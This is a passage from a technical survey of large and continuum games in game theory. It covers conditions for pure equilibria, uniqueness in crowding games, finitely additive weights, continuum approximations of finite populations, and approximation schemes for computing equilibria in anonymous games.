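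One way to satisfy the condition is to label players with points in a square, where the first coordinate determines a player's taste and the second distinguishes her from others with that taste. Each taste then belongs to a continuum of players, who can divide themselves among actions in any proportion. He and his colleagues acknowledge that this may be inappropriate when characteristics are meant to capture what is unique to each individual.

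He and Sun (2018) proved in *The Necessity of Nowhere Equivalence* that when the action set is an interval, or any other uncountable compact set, the condition is necessary and sufficient for every game with the permitted tastes to have a pure equilibrium.

Saturation is a stronger condition that concerns only the set of players, not their tastes. A set of players is saturated if, within any group of positive weight, no countable list of subgroups is enough to build all the others, even ignoring differences of zero weight. The unit interval is not saturated, because we can build all its measurable sets from intervals with rational end points. In a saturated set, we can never identify all the subgroups from players' tastes, so every game with continuous payoffs and a compact set of actions has a pure equilibrium. The first examples were Loeb spaces, which mathematicians construct using infinitesimals.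 M. Ali Khan and Yeneng Sun used them in 1999 to solve the existence problem. Saturated spaces are hard to picture, however, while nowhere equivalence allows familiar spaces such as the square.

The same problem can arise with only two actions if players care about one another's traits. In *Large Games with a Bio-Social Typology*, Khan, Rath and colleagues describe a game in which players of all ages from 0 to 1 choose heads or tails. Each player prefers whichever choice is less common among those younger than her.

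Suppose heads were ahead among the players below some age. Heads would then be ahead at every age between the last one at which the two were level and this one. Every player in between would therefore choose tails, so heads could not have taken the lead. The same argument applies to tails, so the two must be level at every age. Exactly half of the players in every interval of ages must then choose heads, which we have already seen is impossible. If players cared only about the overall shares of heads and tails, Schmeidler's theorem would guarantee a pure equilibrium.

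### Are the existence theorems really different?

It is tempting to rank these models by the generality of their existence theorems. Carmona and Podczeck (2008), in *On the Existence of Pure-Strategy Equilibria in Large Games*, argue that this is pointless, because the main theorems are equivalent. They connect four statements, each about a given set of actions and a given class of payoff functions:

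- sufficiently large finite games have approximate pure equilibria;
- continuum games have equilibrium distributions;
- continuum games have pure equilibria if the set of players is "super-atomless", which amounts to saturation;
- continuum games on the unit interval have pure equilibria if players may use only finitely many of the actions.

Under some technical conditions, if any one of these statements holds, so do the others. Any two true theorems are trivially equivalent, so Carmona and Podczeck allow action sets for which the statements can be false. For instance, if players choose a number strictly between 0 and 1 and each one's payoff is her own number, nobody has a best reply and no equilibrium exists.

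Pure equilibria with finitely many actions can be used to obtain an equilibrium distribution when the actions form an interval. Suppose we replace the interval with finer and finer grids. Schmeidler's theorem gives a pure equilibrium on each grid. As the grids get finer, the strategies may oscillate more and more rapidly, as the narrow stripes did, and have no limit. But a subsequence of the corresponding joint distributions converges, and its limit is an equilibrium distribution for the original game.

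The equivalence is a good reason not to prefer one model just because its theorem looks more general. But the models are not interchangeable, because the game with the bonus still has no pure equilibrium on the unit interval. Mas-Colell's version avoids this problem if we only need to know how many players choose each action, but if we need to know what each player does, we have to choose the set of players more carefully.

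### When the equilibrium is unique

Existence theorems do not show how many equilibria there are. If buses run more often on a route with more passengers, it may be an equilibrium for everyone to take route 1 and also for everyone to take route 2. Milchtaich studies the opposite case, congestion. In his large crowding games, there are finitely many actions, and a player's payoff from each action falls continuously and strictly as more players choose it. Players may differ in how much they mind crowding. He proves that all equilibria of such a game have the same share of players on each action and give each player the same payoff.

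To see why, suppose two equilibria have different shares. Call an action busier if more players choose it in the first equilibrium than in the second, and call a player worse off if her payoff is lower in the first.

- In the first equilibrium, only worse-off players choose busier actions. A busier action pays a player less than it would in the second equilibrium, where it pays at most her equilibrium payoff. If she is not worse off, she can therefore do better with another action.
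- In the second equilibrium, all worse-off players choose busier actions. Any other action pays such a player no more than it does in the first equilibrium, and so less than her payoff in the second.

In the first equilibrium, the share of players on busier actions is therefore at most the share of worse-off players, and in the second it is at least that share. This is a contradiction, because the busier actions by definition have more players in the first equilibrium than in the second.

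Finite games with crowding often have several equilibria. If three people choose among three equally good cafés and hate company, all six ways of giving each person her own café are equilibria. Someone might like to swap with another person, but if she moves alone, she makes the other café crowded. With a continuum of players, one person's arrival doesn't change how crowded a café is.

Even when the equilibrium shares are unique, different players may make up those shares. Suppose traffic slows road B too, so that it takes 20 minutes plus 30 times the share of drivers on it. The equilibrium still has 5/6 of the drivers on A, and both roads take 25 minutes. If the population consists of two equal groups with the same tastes, the drivers on A could include 5/6 of each group, or all of one and 2/3 of the other. If driving on B instead feels one minute longer to the second group, all its members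 take A, along with 2/3 of the first group, and no other split is an equilibrium.

Milchtaich proves that the second case is typical. Two groups can trade places like this only if they share at least two best replies, and a slight change in tastes is enough to prevent it. Three or more groups can trade places in a cycle, but a slight change in tastes prevents that too. Outside a set of exceptional games, the equilibrium of a large crowding game is therefore unique except for which members of a group of identical players choose each action.

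### Should every group of players have a weight?

All the models so far assume that weights are countably additive: if a group is divided into a sequence of separate subgroups, the weights of the subgroups add up to the weight of the whole. Because of this assumption, some sets of players in the unit interval cannot have a weight. If players choose freely, those who choose road A may form a set that is not measurable, and then its share and the payoffs are undefined. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues recall that Lloyd Shapley raised this problem with Schmeidler in the early 1970s.

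Pradeep Dubey and Shapley later added a second objection. A measurable profile is continuous except on a set of players with arbitrarily small weight, so players with neighbouring labels tend to act alike. But labels are only names, and players in a non-cooperative game are supposed to decide independently. The even spread of actions required neighbours to act differently everywhere, so no measurable profile could produce it.

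Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues respond by giving every set of players a weight, which in general means giving up countable additivity. For example, we could label the players 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let a group's weight be its long-run proportion of the list, so that the even-numbered players have weight 1/2. We can extend these weights to every group. Each player has weight zero but the whole population has weight 1, so the weights are only finitely additive, meaning that they add up correctly for finitely many disjoint groups but not for every infinite sequence of them.

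Without countable additivity, there may be no exact equilibrium even with two actions. Suppose player k gains 1/k − x by joining a club, where x is the share of players who join. If x is zero, everyone wants to join, which would make x equal to 1. If x is positive, only the finitely many players with k below 1/x want to join, which would make x zero. Countable additivity would prevent this, because the share of players who want to join would have to approach 1 as x fell towards zero, whereas here that share is zero for every positive x.

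Approximate equilibria still exist. If nobody joins the club, only the first 99 players could gain more than 0.01 by joining, and together they have zero weight. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that games with finitely many actions have such equilibria for every positive error, under mild conditions on payoffs. They also cite Khan, Qiao and colleagues (2020). *Modeling large societies* shows that an exact equilibrium is guaranteed for every game on a given set of players only if the weights are countably additive. So a modeller who gives every group a weight can't guarantee that every game has an exact equilibrium.

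Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026), in *All Games Have Equilibria*, appear to avoid this choice. They prove that every game with bounded payoffs, whatever its sets of players and actions, has a mixed-strategy equilibrium if the probabilities need only be finitely additive. The club game therefore has one, but it is unusual because the expected share of members does not match what the individual players do. All but finitely many players are certain to stay out if the expected share is positive, and all of them are certain to join if it is zero.

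Finitely additive probabilities make this possible because they can represent the limit of a sequence of profiles. Suppose only the first n players join, and let n grow. Every player eventually joins, but the share of members is zero at each stage, so in the limit everyone joins and the share is still zero. The theorem does not contradict the earlier result, which concerned equilibria where the share comes directly from the players' choices.

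Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe say they do not yet fully understand how their equilibria relate to Schmeidler's. We can always extend countably additive weights to every group of players, but there are many such extensions, and the equilibria might depend on which one we choose. Their preliminary results use Mas-Colell's joint distributions, and they conjecture that different extensions lead to different exact equilibria that no continuous function distinguishes.

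Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe also question the usual assumption that players know the true distribution of actions. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues had already relaxed it by letting each player respond to a belief that only has to be roughly consistent with what she can observe, such as her peers' behaviour. Khan and colleagues want to go further and study populations in which social media companies select what each person sees.

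## How well does a continuum describe a large finite population?

A continuum game usually describes a large finite one well if payoffs change gradually with the share of players choosing each action and the players choose independently. Its equilibria are then approximate equilibria of the finite game, and the error shrinks as the population grows. But if payoffs jump at a threshold, or if the same news changes many players' choices at once, the continuum game can describe even a population of millions poorly.

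### Two sources of error

When finitely many players randomise, the share who choose an action varies by chance. Each player's own choice also slightly affects that share. A continuum game ignores both effects.

Suppose n players each choose an action independently with probability p. The share who choose it has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is at most 1/(2√n), while one player's choice can change that share by 1/n.

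| Players | Largest standard deviation of the share | Weight of one player |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 percentage points | 1 percentage point |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 0.01 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 points | 0.0001 points |

Chance variation is the larger effect and shrinks more slowly, but it does not always matter. Take the commuters for whom road A takes 30x minutes, where x is the share of drivers on it, and road B takes 25. In the continuum, 5/6 of them take A. Now suppose n commuters each take A with probability 5/6. Traffic varies from day to day, but this variation does not change a commuter's average time on A, because travel time is proportional to traffic. Her own car does add to the traffic, so her average journey on A lasts 25 + 5/n minutes. With 100 commuters that is 25.05 minutes, and she could save an average of 2.5 seconds a day by always taking B.

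In the exact symmetric equilibrium, each commuter takes A with probability 0.75 when there are three commuters and about 0.832 when there are 100. This probability approaches 5/6 as the number of commuters grows.

### From finite games to the continuum and back

Chen, Wu and Xu (2020), in *A Unifying Closed Graph Property for Equilibria in Large Games*, consider a sequence of finite games with a compact set of actions and continuous payoffs. Each player's weight shrinks to zero, and the distribution of payoff functions approaches that of a continuum game. They prove that if the average strategies in equilibria of the finite games converge, some equilibrium of the continuum game, possibly a mixed one, has that limit as its average strategy.

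The proof uses Chebyshev's inequality to show that the share of the n players choosing an action differs from its expected value by more than ω with probability at most 1/(nω²). For 10,000 players and ω = 0.05, this is 4%. In a large game, the distribution of actions is therefore almost certain, and one player's choice hardly changes it. If a positive share of players could gain a fixed amount by deviating in the limit, then by continuity some players could also gain by deviating in the large finite games. This would contradict the assumption that those games are in equilibrium.

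In the other direction, we can expect only approximate equilibria, since the even split in the majority–minority game is an exact equilibrium only in the continuum. Carmona (2003), in *Nash and Limit Equilibria of Games with a Continuum of Players*, shows that a pure profile is an equilibrium of a continuum game exactly when it is an ε-equilibrium, with ε shrinking to zero, in some sequence of finite games. These games use growing samples of the continuum's players, and the samples must come to resemble the whole population in both payoffs and choices. This ε-equilibrium is slightly looser than the usual one, because it allows a fraction ε of the players to gain more than ε by deviating.

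For this to work with every representative sample, Carmona assumes that payoffs are equicontinuous. Continuity means that a small enough change in the shares has little effect on a player's payoff. Equicontinuity means that the same standard of "small enough" works for all players and, when we compare games of different sizes, for all the sizes too.

In *On the Existence of Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria in Large Games*, Carmona (2004) constructs games whose payoffs are continuous at every population size but get steeper as the population grows. He starts from a game much like the majority–minority game, in which somebody can always gain a little by switching, and multiplies the payoffs by a factor that grows with the population to stop this gain from shrinking. However many players there are, these games have no 1/4-equilibrium in which fewer than a quarter of the players randomise.

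Limiting the payoff's slope prevents this. Gradwohl and Kalai (2021), in *Large Games*, point out that if a payoff changes at most M times as fast as the share of others choosing an action, one opponent can change it by at most M/(n − 1). With M = 2 and a population of 201, each opponent's influence is at most 0.01.

### When payoffs jump

With a threshold, the slope is infinite. Suppose again that road A takes 10 minutes if fewer than half of the drivers use it and an hour otherwise, so the continuum game has no equilibrium. With 100 drivers, 49 taking A and 51 taking B is an exact equilibrium. Those on A need only 10 minutes, and anyone who joined them would cause a jam and need an hour. The same is true of any larger even number of drivers, with one fewer than half on A. As the population grows, the share on A approaches one half. In the continuum, A is jammed at that share, so the limit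 of these equilibria is not an equilibrium.

The drivers can also randomise. They are indifferent if A jams on 30% of the days they take it, because 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 60 = 25. In a large population, each driver then takes A with a probability just below one half. The share on A hardly varies from day to day, but it crosses the threshold on many days. A continuum model has a single value of x, so it cannot represent a road that is clear on some days and jammed on others.

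Conversely, an equilibrium of the continuum game may not be an equilibrium of a large finite game. Suppose everyone gets 1 if more than half of the population chooses red, and 0 otherwise. In the continuum nobody can affect the result, so an even split between red and blue is an equilibrium. But if a million people split evenly, any player who chose blue could raise her payoff from 0 to 1 by switching to red.

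### Copying the continuum strategy

If the continuum is a good approximation, players in a finite game might do what they would do in the continuum. Chen, Wu and Xu (2025), in *The equilibrium properties of direct strategy profiles in games with many players*, ask when this works. A plan such as "5/6 of the drivers take A" does not specify which road each driver takes, so they first convert it into a symmetric equilibrium, mixed if necessary. Each player in the finite game then copies the strategy of the continuum players who share her payoff function.

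In the two-road example, the travel time on road a is twice the share of drivers using it, and the travel time on road b equals the share using it. In the continuum equilibrium, a third of the drivers therefore use a. If n drivers each choose a with probability 1/3, no driver can reduce her expected travel time by more than 1/(3n) by changing her strategy.

Copying strategies from a continuum equilibrium into a finite game can fail badly if players with almost the same payoffs use very different strategies. In Chen and colleagues' counterexample, each player has a label i between 0 and 1 and chooses action 0 or 1. Her payoff is i + (a − x)², where a is her action and x is the share of players choosing 1, so she prefers the less common action. In one continuum equilibrium, players with irrational labels choose 1 with probability 1 − i, and players with rational labels choose 1 for certain.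 The rational labels have zero weight, so x is 1/2 and everyone is indifferent. But if 100 players have the labels 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, all their labels are rational, so they all choose 1, and each could gain about 0.98 by switching.

To exclude such cases, Chen and colleagues require that strategies vary continuously with payoff functions, except perhaps for a group of players with zero weight. This always holds if there are finitely many payoff functions. Under this condition, copying produces an ε-equilibrium whose error tends to zero. The choices players make after randomising also form an approximate equilibrium, with a probability that tends to one.

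Chen and colleagues compare this to drivers choosing at random among the best routes a navigation app recommends. But drivers must also choose the routes in the right proportions. A commuter who is indifferent between routes A and B has no reason to take A with probability 5/6 rather than 1/2, and if everyone tossed a fair coin, A would take only about 15 minutes.

### When players learn what the others did

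A player's equilibrium strategy is a best reply to what she expects the others to do, but she may regret her choice once she sees what they did. *Large Robust Games* (Kalai, 2004) shows that this regret matters much less in large games. Equilibria remain approximate equilibria even if players move in turn, see some of the earlier choices, revise their own, make commitments or talk to one another.

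In an example from Kalai's 2002 draft of the article, each person buys either computer I or computer M. She is equally likely to prefer either, and only she knows her preference. She gets 0.1 if she buys her favourite, plus 0.9 times the share of the others who buy the same computer as she does. Everyone buying her favourite is an equilibrium, because each person expects the others to split evenly. If only two people play and one buys first, the other will want to copy her. In a larger group, someone who bought her favourite regrets it only if more than about 56% of the others bought the other computer. The probability of regret is 38% with ten others and about 0.02% with 1,000.

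Kalai (2001), in *Ex-Post Stability in Large Games*, proves a general version under four assumptions.

- There are finitely many actions and finitely many types, where a type is a private characteristic such as a favourite computer.
- The players' types are independent of one another.
- A player's payoff depends on her own type and action, and on the share of the others with each combination of type and action.
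- Payoffs are equicontinuous across all the games considered.

In every equilibrium of every such game with n players, the probability that anyone could gain more than ε by changing her action, after seeing everybody's type and action, is then at most ABⁿ. The constants A and B, with B below 1, may depend on ε but are the same for every n, every such game and every equilibrium.

For large n, the proof gives A = 2c and B = e^(−2δ²), where c is the number of combinations of type and action, and δ is how far the shares can move without changing anyone's incentives much. In the computer example, c is 4. If δ is 0.05, the bound is about 5% with 1,000 players and about 10⁻²¹ with 10,000. With 100 players it is above 1 and therefore uninformative. The exponential rate makes the bound small only when the population is large compared with 1/δ².

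Players can feel regret more often with partial information than with full information. Kalai gives the example of a parent who does not insure a child's car. An accident is unlikely, so the parent will probably not regret the decision in the end, but may well regret it on a night when the child is late home. Kalai shows that if a player with partial information could gain more than ε + ζ by switching, the probability that she could gain more than ε with full information must exceed ζ. Regret under partial information can therefore be at most 1/ζ times as likely as regret under full information. Allowing for all n players multiplies the bound by n, but Bⁿ shrinks so quickly that this makes little difference.

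The theorem does not help us choose among equilibria, because all of them are robust. Everyone buying I, for example, is just as robust as everyone buying M. The equilibria that survive in sequential versions of the game are only Nash equilibria, so they may rely on later players responding against their own interest.

Besides thresholds, the continuity assumption excludes games in which one player's influence on the others does not shrink to zero as the population grows. Suppose one buyer is an expert and everyone else wants only to match her choice. If the others choose by tossing coins, about half of them will regret their choice when they learn what she bought, however many of them there are.

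Independence matters just as much. Gradwohl and Kalai describe people deciding whether to stay in on the evening of a television programme that is equally likely to be good or bad. Two thirds of them know which it is and go out only if it is bad. The others want to go out only if fewer than half of the population does, so they would like to go out when the programme is good and stay in when it is bad, but they have to decide without knowing which it is. Adding players does not make the number who go out more predictable, because the informed players all respond to the same programme.

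### Exact pure equilibria

Approximate equilibria are not always satisfactory, because small gains may still tempt players to switch actions. *Strict pure strategy Nash equilibria in large finite-player games* (Carmona and Podczeck, 2021) shows that large finite games typically have exact pure equilibria. These equilibria are also strict. Each player has only one best reply, so nobody needs to be told which of several equally good actions to take.

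Their players choose from continuous ranges, such as quantities or prices. Payoffs are twice continuously differentiable and depend on the other players' actions only through a few summary statistics, such as their average. Best replies always lie strictly inside the range, which is a strong assumption.

To see why exact equilibria are typical, suppose every player's best action is f(m) when the others' average action is m. A continuum equilibrium is a point where the graph of f meets the line f(m) = m. If the graph crosses the line, a slight change in the game, such as replacing the continuum with a large finite population, moves the crossing point but does not remove it. If the graph only touches the line, a slight change may leave no equilibrium nearby. Carmona and Podczeck show that the well-behaved games are generic, meaning that they remain well behaved after any small enough change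 and that every continuum game has well-behaved games arbitrarily close to it.

They report similar results for finitely many actions in a companion paper. The majority–minority game shows how exceptional a failure can be, because a small change in payoffs gives it a pure equilibrium. In the original game with 100 players, strategy 2 gives everyone 0.5. If it instead gives 0.49 to 25 of the 50 majority-seekers and 25 of the 50 minority-seekers, and 0.51 to everyone else, there is a pure equilibrium in which the players who would get 0.49 from strategy 2 choose strategy 1 and the rest choose strategy 2. Strategy 1 is then worth between 0.495 and 0.505 to every player, so each strictly prefers her own choice.

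### Imagining a small influence

Some continuum equilibria look absurd. Suppose each player chooses 0 or 1 and everyone's payoff is the average choice. With n players, choosing 1 is always better, because it raises the average by 1/n whatever the others do. But in the continuum nobody can affect the average, so every profile is an equilibrium, including the one in which everyone chooses 0. That profile is also an ε-equilibrium of a large finite game, since each player loses only 1/n by choosing 0.

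Barlo and Carmona (2011), in *Strategic Behavior in Non-Atomic Games*, propose a refinement called strategic equilibrium. Each player in the continuum imagines that she alone has a small weight ε in the distribution of actions. A strategic equilibrium is a limit of equilibria of this modified game as ε shrinks to zero. In the example, everyone with an imagined influence chooses 1, so almost everyone chooses 1 in the only strategic equilibrium. They prove that a strategic equilibrium exists under standard assumptions and is always an equilibrium of the original game.

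They also apply the idea to an election in which parties win seats in proportion to their votes. In the continuum any pattern of voting is an equilibrium, even one where all left-wing voters support the far right or nobody votes. If everyone else votes and a player imagines having a weight of 1%, voting for her favourite party instead of another moves 1% of the seats to her favourite, and she would still gain if the weight were smaller. In the only strategic equilibrium, almost everyone votes for their favourite party, unless nearly everyone has the same favourite.

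Barlo and Carmona acknowledge that the players in the modified game are not fully rational, because each ignores that the others also imagine having an influence. The refinement also only breaks ties. If voting takes any effort, a small enough influence on an election with many other voters does not justify that effort.

Carmona and Podczeck, by contrast, argue that no continuum equilibrium in their model is an artefact, because each is a limit of strict equilibria of finite games. The two views are compatible because those finite games may have slightly different payoffs. In the average-choice game, a bonus of 2/n for choosing 0 makes 0 the better choice for everyone, and the bonus shrinks to zero as n grows. So the refinement is convincing only if we know the payoffs to within about 1/n. In a population of a million, almost any other consideration could matter more to a player than their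 own influence on the average.

### Smoothing by noise

Chance variation causes error in the continuum model, but it can also make finite games easier to approximate. Peretz, Schreiber and Schulte-Geers (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Perturbed Anonymous Games*, describe a party at which some people want an even number of guests and others an odd number. One person's decision always changes whether the number is odd or even, so the game has no pure equilibrium, exact or approximate, however many people there are.

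Now suppose each person follows her plan with probability 1 − δ and otherwise tosses a coin. If δ is 0.05 and there are 100 other people, the probability that an even number of them go is between 49.7% and 50.3%, whatever they plan. Everyone is then almost indifferent, so any set of plans is close to an equilibrium.

The same trick works in every anonymous game. When one opponent changes her plan, the distribution of the count shifts by at most one place, and a widely spread distribution hardly changes when it shifts by one. With k strategies, a noisy player picks among all k at random. Peretz and colleagues calculate the largest influence λ that one opponent's plan can have on a player's expected payoff. For large n it is approximately

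λ ≈ (1 − δ)/√(πnδ(1 − δ/2)) for two strategies, and

λ ≈ (1 − δ)√(k/(πnδ)) for three or more.

With 10,000 players, two strategies and δ = 0.05, this is about 0.024, but without noise it could be 1. With three or more strategies, the worst case occurs when an opponent moves between two strategies that nobody else plans to use. Other players end up on these strategies only through noise, so the number of players using them varies least.

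*Query Complexity of Approximate Equilibria in Anonymous Games* had used this smoothing for two strategies, and *Playing Anonymous Games using Simple Strategies* (2016) extended it to any number. The 2016 bound on λ grows like k^4.5, while Peretz and colleagues' bound grows like √k. With ten strategies, the 2016 bound is about 10,000 times larger, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Once influence is small, Azrieli and Shmaya's theorem guarantees an approximate pure equilibrium in the players' plans. Carrying out these noisy plans gives an ε-equilibrium of the original game with ε = δ + 2kλ. More noise reduces λ but makes players choose badly more often. The best amount of noise gives an error of order k/n^(1/3). With two strategies, this is about 0.15 for 10,000 players and 0.03 for a million. The error is much larger than for Lipschitz payoffs, but the result does not require payoffs to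 be continuous.

However, noise does not fix the continuum model. With 10,000 players and δ = 0.05, noise gives the count a standard deviation of only about 16 people, or 0.16% of the population. That is enough to hide one person's decision, but a road with a threshold can still go from almost always clear to almost always jammed when the planned share of drivers on it rises by one percentage point.

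## How can an approximate equilibrium be computed quickly?

An algorithm can find an ε-equilibrium of an anonymous game in time polynomial in the number of players, for any fixed number of strategies and any fixed error ε. Such an algorithm is called a polynomial-time approximation scheme (PTAS). It does not require Lipschitz payoffs, and players may have different payoff functions. A player's expected payoff depends on her opponents' mixed strategies only through the probability distribution of the count vector. Two profiles that produce nearly the same distribution are therefore nearly interchangeable, so the algorithm needs to examine only one of them.

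### Replacing one profile with another

Suppose a player has three opponents who each choose strategy 1 with probability 1/3. Replacing these probabilities with 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 leaves the average number who choose strategy 1 unchanged.

| Opponents choosing strategy 1 | Probabilities 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Probabilities 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.296 | 0.281 | −0.015 |
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.469 | +0.024 |
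| 2 | 0.222 | 0.219 | −0.003 |
| 3 | 0.037 | 0.031 | −0.006 |

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Here the difference is largest for the event that exactly one opponent chooses strategy 1, and the distance is about 0.024. We can turn the first distribution into the second by moving 0.024 of probability from the other counts to a count of one. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so this changes the expected payoff from any strategy by at most 0.024. The change reaches this limit if the player gets 1 when exactly one opponent chooses strategy 1 and 0 otherwise.

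A strategy that was a best reply to the old probabilities has a payoff within about 0.05 of the best reply's payoff under the new ones, because its own payoff may have fallen by 0.024 and another strategy's may have risen by as much. *Playing Anonymous Games using Simple Strategies* states the general rule that a distance of ε adds at most 2ε to what a player can gain by deviating.

To find the distribution of the count, we add the opponents one at a time. If the next opponent chooses strategy 1 with probability p, then

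new P(m) = (1 − p) × old P(m) + p × old P(m − 1),

because a count of m arises either from m earlier opponents and not this one, or from m − 1 earlier opponents and this one.

| Opponents added so far | P(0) | P(1) | P(2) | P(3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 | | |
| 1/4, 1/4 | 9/16 | 6/16 | 1/16 | |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 9/32 | 15/32 | 7/32 | 1/32 |

This is a dynamic programme, a calculation that stores intermediate results and reuses them. With 20 opponents it fills in 230 entries, while listing every combination of their choices would require about a million entries. With k strategies, the formula has one term for each strategy the next opponent might choose, and the work is of order knᵏ.

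### Why simple rounding fails

There are infinitely many mixed profiles, so an algorithm has to restrict the probabilities to a grid, such as multiples of 1/10. Rounding each player's probability to the nearest grid point does not work. Suppose each of 100 players chooses strategy 1 with probability 0.01. The chance that at least one of them chooses it is 63%, but rounding changes every player's probability to zero, which reduces that chance to zero.

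Rounding some players' probabilities up and others' down works better. If ten of the 100 players choose strategy 1 with probability 0.1 and the rest never do, the average count is still one, and the total variation distance from the original distribution is only 0.027. In their 2007 paper, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou prove that such a rounding always exists for two strategies. With a grid of multiples of 1/z, the distance is at most of order 1/√z, however many players there are. If the bound grew with the number of players, larger games would need finer grids to keep the same accuracy.

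The rounding also never adds a strategy to a player's mixture. In an equilibrium, all the strategies a player uses are best replies, so she is almost equally happy with any rounded mixture of them.

### The first scheme

These results guarantee that some approximate equilibrium lies on the grid. To find it, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou treat each grid probability as a separate strategy and look for an approximate pure equilibrium of the enlarged game.

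1. They list every way to divide the players among the grid strategies, recording only how many players use each one. With 20 players and the grid 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1, there are 10,626 divisions, compared with 95 trillion ways to assign grid strategies to named players.
2. For each division, they check which grid strategies each player would accept. They take one player off the grid strategy in question, compute the distribution of the others' count with the dynamic programme, and test whether every pure strategy in the mixture is within ε of her best one.
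3. They try to give every player a grid strategy that she accepts while keeping the numbers in the division. This is the same kind of assignment problem that Brandt and colleagues solved for pure equilibria, and standard algorithms for flows in networks solve it quickly.
4. They stop at the first division for which this succeeds.

We can try this on the commuters when road B feels like 35 minutes to Cleo, using the grid 0, 1/2 and 1 for the probability of taking road A. One of the ten divisions puts two players at 1/2 and one at 1. If Ana is at 1/2, the others put 1.5 cars on A on average, so both roads take her 25 minutes and she accepts 1/2. If she is at 1, the others put one car on A on average, so A takes her 20 minutes and she accepts 1. The same is true of Ben. Cleo accepts only 1, because she always prefers A. Cleo must therefore be the player at 1, with Ana and Ben at 1/2, which is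 the mixed equilibrium we found earlier.

An error of ε requires a grid with about 1/ε² points, so the number of divisions and the running time are both n^O(1/ε²), where the O hides a constant factor in the exponent. Even if that constant is 1, the exponent is about 100 for ε = 0.1, and doubling the number of players would multiply the running time by about 10³⁰.

Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2008) extend the scheme to any fixed number of strategies. Proving that the rounding works is much harder here, because with three strategies, knowing how many players choose one of them reveals little about how the rest divide between the other two. They represent each player's choice as a series of steps down a decision tree that ends in a choice between two strategies, and round the probabilities of that last choice. The distance shrinks roughly like z^(−1/5), so halving the error requires a grid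 about 32 times as fine, compared with four times for two strategies.

The running time is n raised to a power of order 2^(k²) × (f(k)/ε)^(6k), where f(k) grows very fast. With three strategies and ε = 0.1, the exponent is at least of order 10¹⁸. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou acknowledge that this is not practical, but they showed that the running time is polynomial in the number of players for every fixed ε and k.

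### Few mixers or identical mixers

The first improvement came from a better description of approximate equilibria in games with two strategies. *An Efficient PTAS for Two-Strategy Anonymous Games* proves that, for every ε, such a game has an ε-equilibrium in which either at most about 1/ε³ players randomise, with probabilities on a grid of spacing about ε², or all the players who randomise use the same probability.

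The first step of the proof is to round the probabilities that are very close to 0 or 1. As in the example with 100 players, some move to the end point and others move slightly away from it. When many people each do something with a small probability, the distribution of the number who do it depends almost entirely on the sum of their probabilities, so the rounding hardly changes it.

If many players are still randomising, the number of them who choose strategy 1 has nearly a normal distribution, which depends only on its mean and variance. Suppose 50 players choose strategy 1 with probability 0.2 and 50 with probability 0.4. The number who choose it has mean 30 and variance 20. The mean and variance are the same if 90 players instead use probability 1/3 and the other ten never choose strategy 1, and the total variation distance between the two distributions is only about 0.001. If few players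 are still randomising, the normal approximation is too crude, but the algorithm needs the grid only for those few.

Searching for identical mixers is easy. The algorithm tries every number of mixers, every probability on a fine grid and every number of players who always choose strategy 1, then assigns players to these roles as before. The search for a small group of mixers is slower, but its running time depends mainly on ε. The total time is poly(n) × (1/ε)^O(1/ε²), where poly(n) is a fixed power of n. The exponent of n no longer depends on ε, so doubling the number of players multiplies the time by the same factor whatever ε is.

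### Matching moments

The mean and variance are the first two in a list of summary numbers called moments. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou show in *On Oblivious PTAS's for Nash Equilibrium* (2018, the extended version of a 2009 conference paper) that matching more moments makes two distributions close even when few players randomise.

Suppose two lists of n probabilities, none above 1/2, have the same sum, the same sum of squares, and so on up to the sum of dth powers. This is equivalent to the two counts having the same first d moments. Their total variation distance is then at most

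20 × (d + 1)^(1/4) × 2^(−(d + 1)/2),

which is about 0.03 for d = 20 and 0.001 for d = 30. The number of players does not appear in the bound.

Suppose three opponents have probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5. The list 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 has the same sum but a different sum of squares, and its distance from the original is 0.039. The list 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 matches both the sum and the sum of squares, and its distance is 0.016.

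To prove the bound, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou write the distribution of the count as a binomial distribution with the same mean plus a series of corrections. The first d terms of this series depend only on the first d power sums, so they are the same for both lists. The remaining terms shrink exponentially with d.

An algorithm can therefore search over moments instead of lists of probabilities. It first looks for an equilibrium in which all mixers are identical. If it finds none, it proceeds as follows.

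1. It guesses how many players choose each pure strategy, how many randomise with probability at most 1/2, and how many with probability above 1/2. For the last group, it uses the probability of choosing the other strategy when it applies the bound.
2. It guesses the first d power sums for both groups of mixers, where d is about 3 log₂(320/ε). For ε = 0.1, this is 35 sums for each group.
3. For each player and each grid probability, it subtracts her own contribution from these totals. What is left describes her opponents well enough to estimate her payoffs, so the algorithm can list the probabilities that are nearly best for her.
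4. It uses another dynamic programme to choose one probability from each player's list so that the totals agree with the guesses.

The estimates in the third step can be wrong by up to ε/4, so the algorithm accepts a probability if the player's estimated gain from deviating is at most 3ε/4. Her true gain is then at most ε.

This scheme uses the game's payoffs to decide which mixed strategies to combine. The earlier schemes work through a list of candidates fixed in advance and use the game only to test them, and Daskalakis and Papadimitriou prove that such methods cannot be nearly as fast in general. In *The Fourier Transform of Poisson Multinomial Distributions and Its Algorithmic Applications*, Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart report that their own earlier work gives a further gain for two strategies. The last column of the table sets the hidden constants to 1 and uses logarithms to base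 2, so it shows only how the bounds compare.

| Method for two strategies | Running time | Part that depends on ε, for ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Grid for every player | n^O(1/ε²) | n¹⁰⁰ |
| Few mixers or identical mixers | poly(n) × (1/ε)^O(1/ε²) | 10¹⁰⁰ |
| Matching moments | poly(n) × (1/ε)^O(log²(1/ε)) | 10¹¹ |
| Sharper moment matching | poly(n) × (1/ε)^O(log(1/ε)) | about 2,000 |

### More than two strategies

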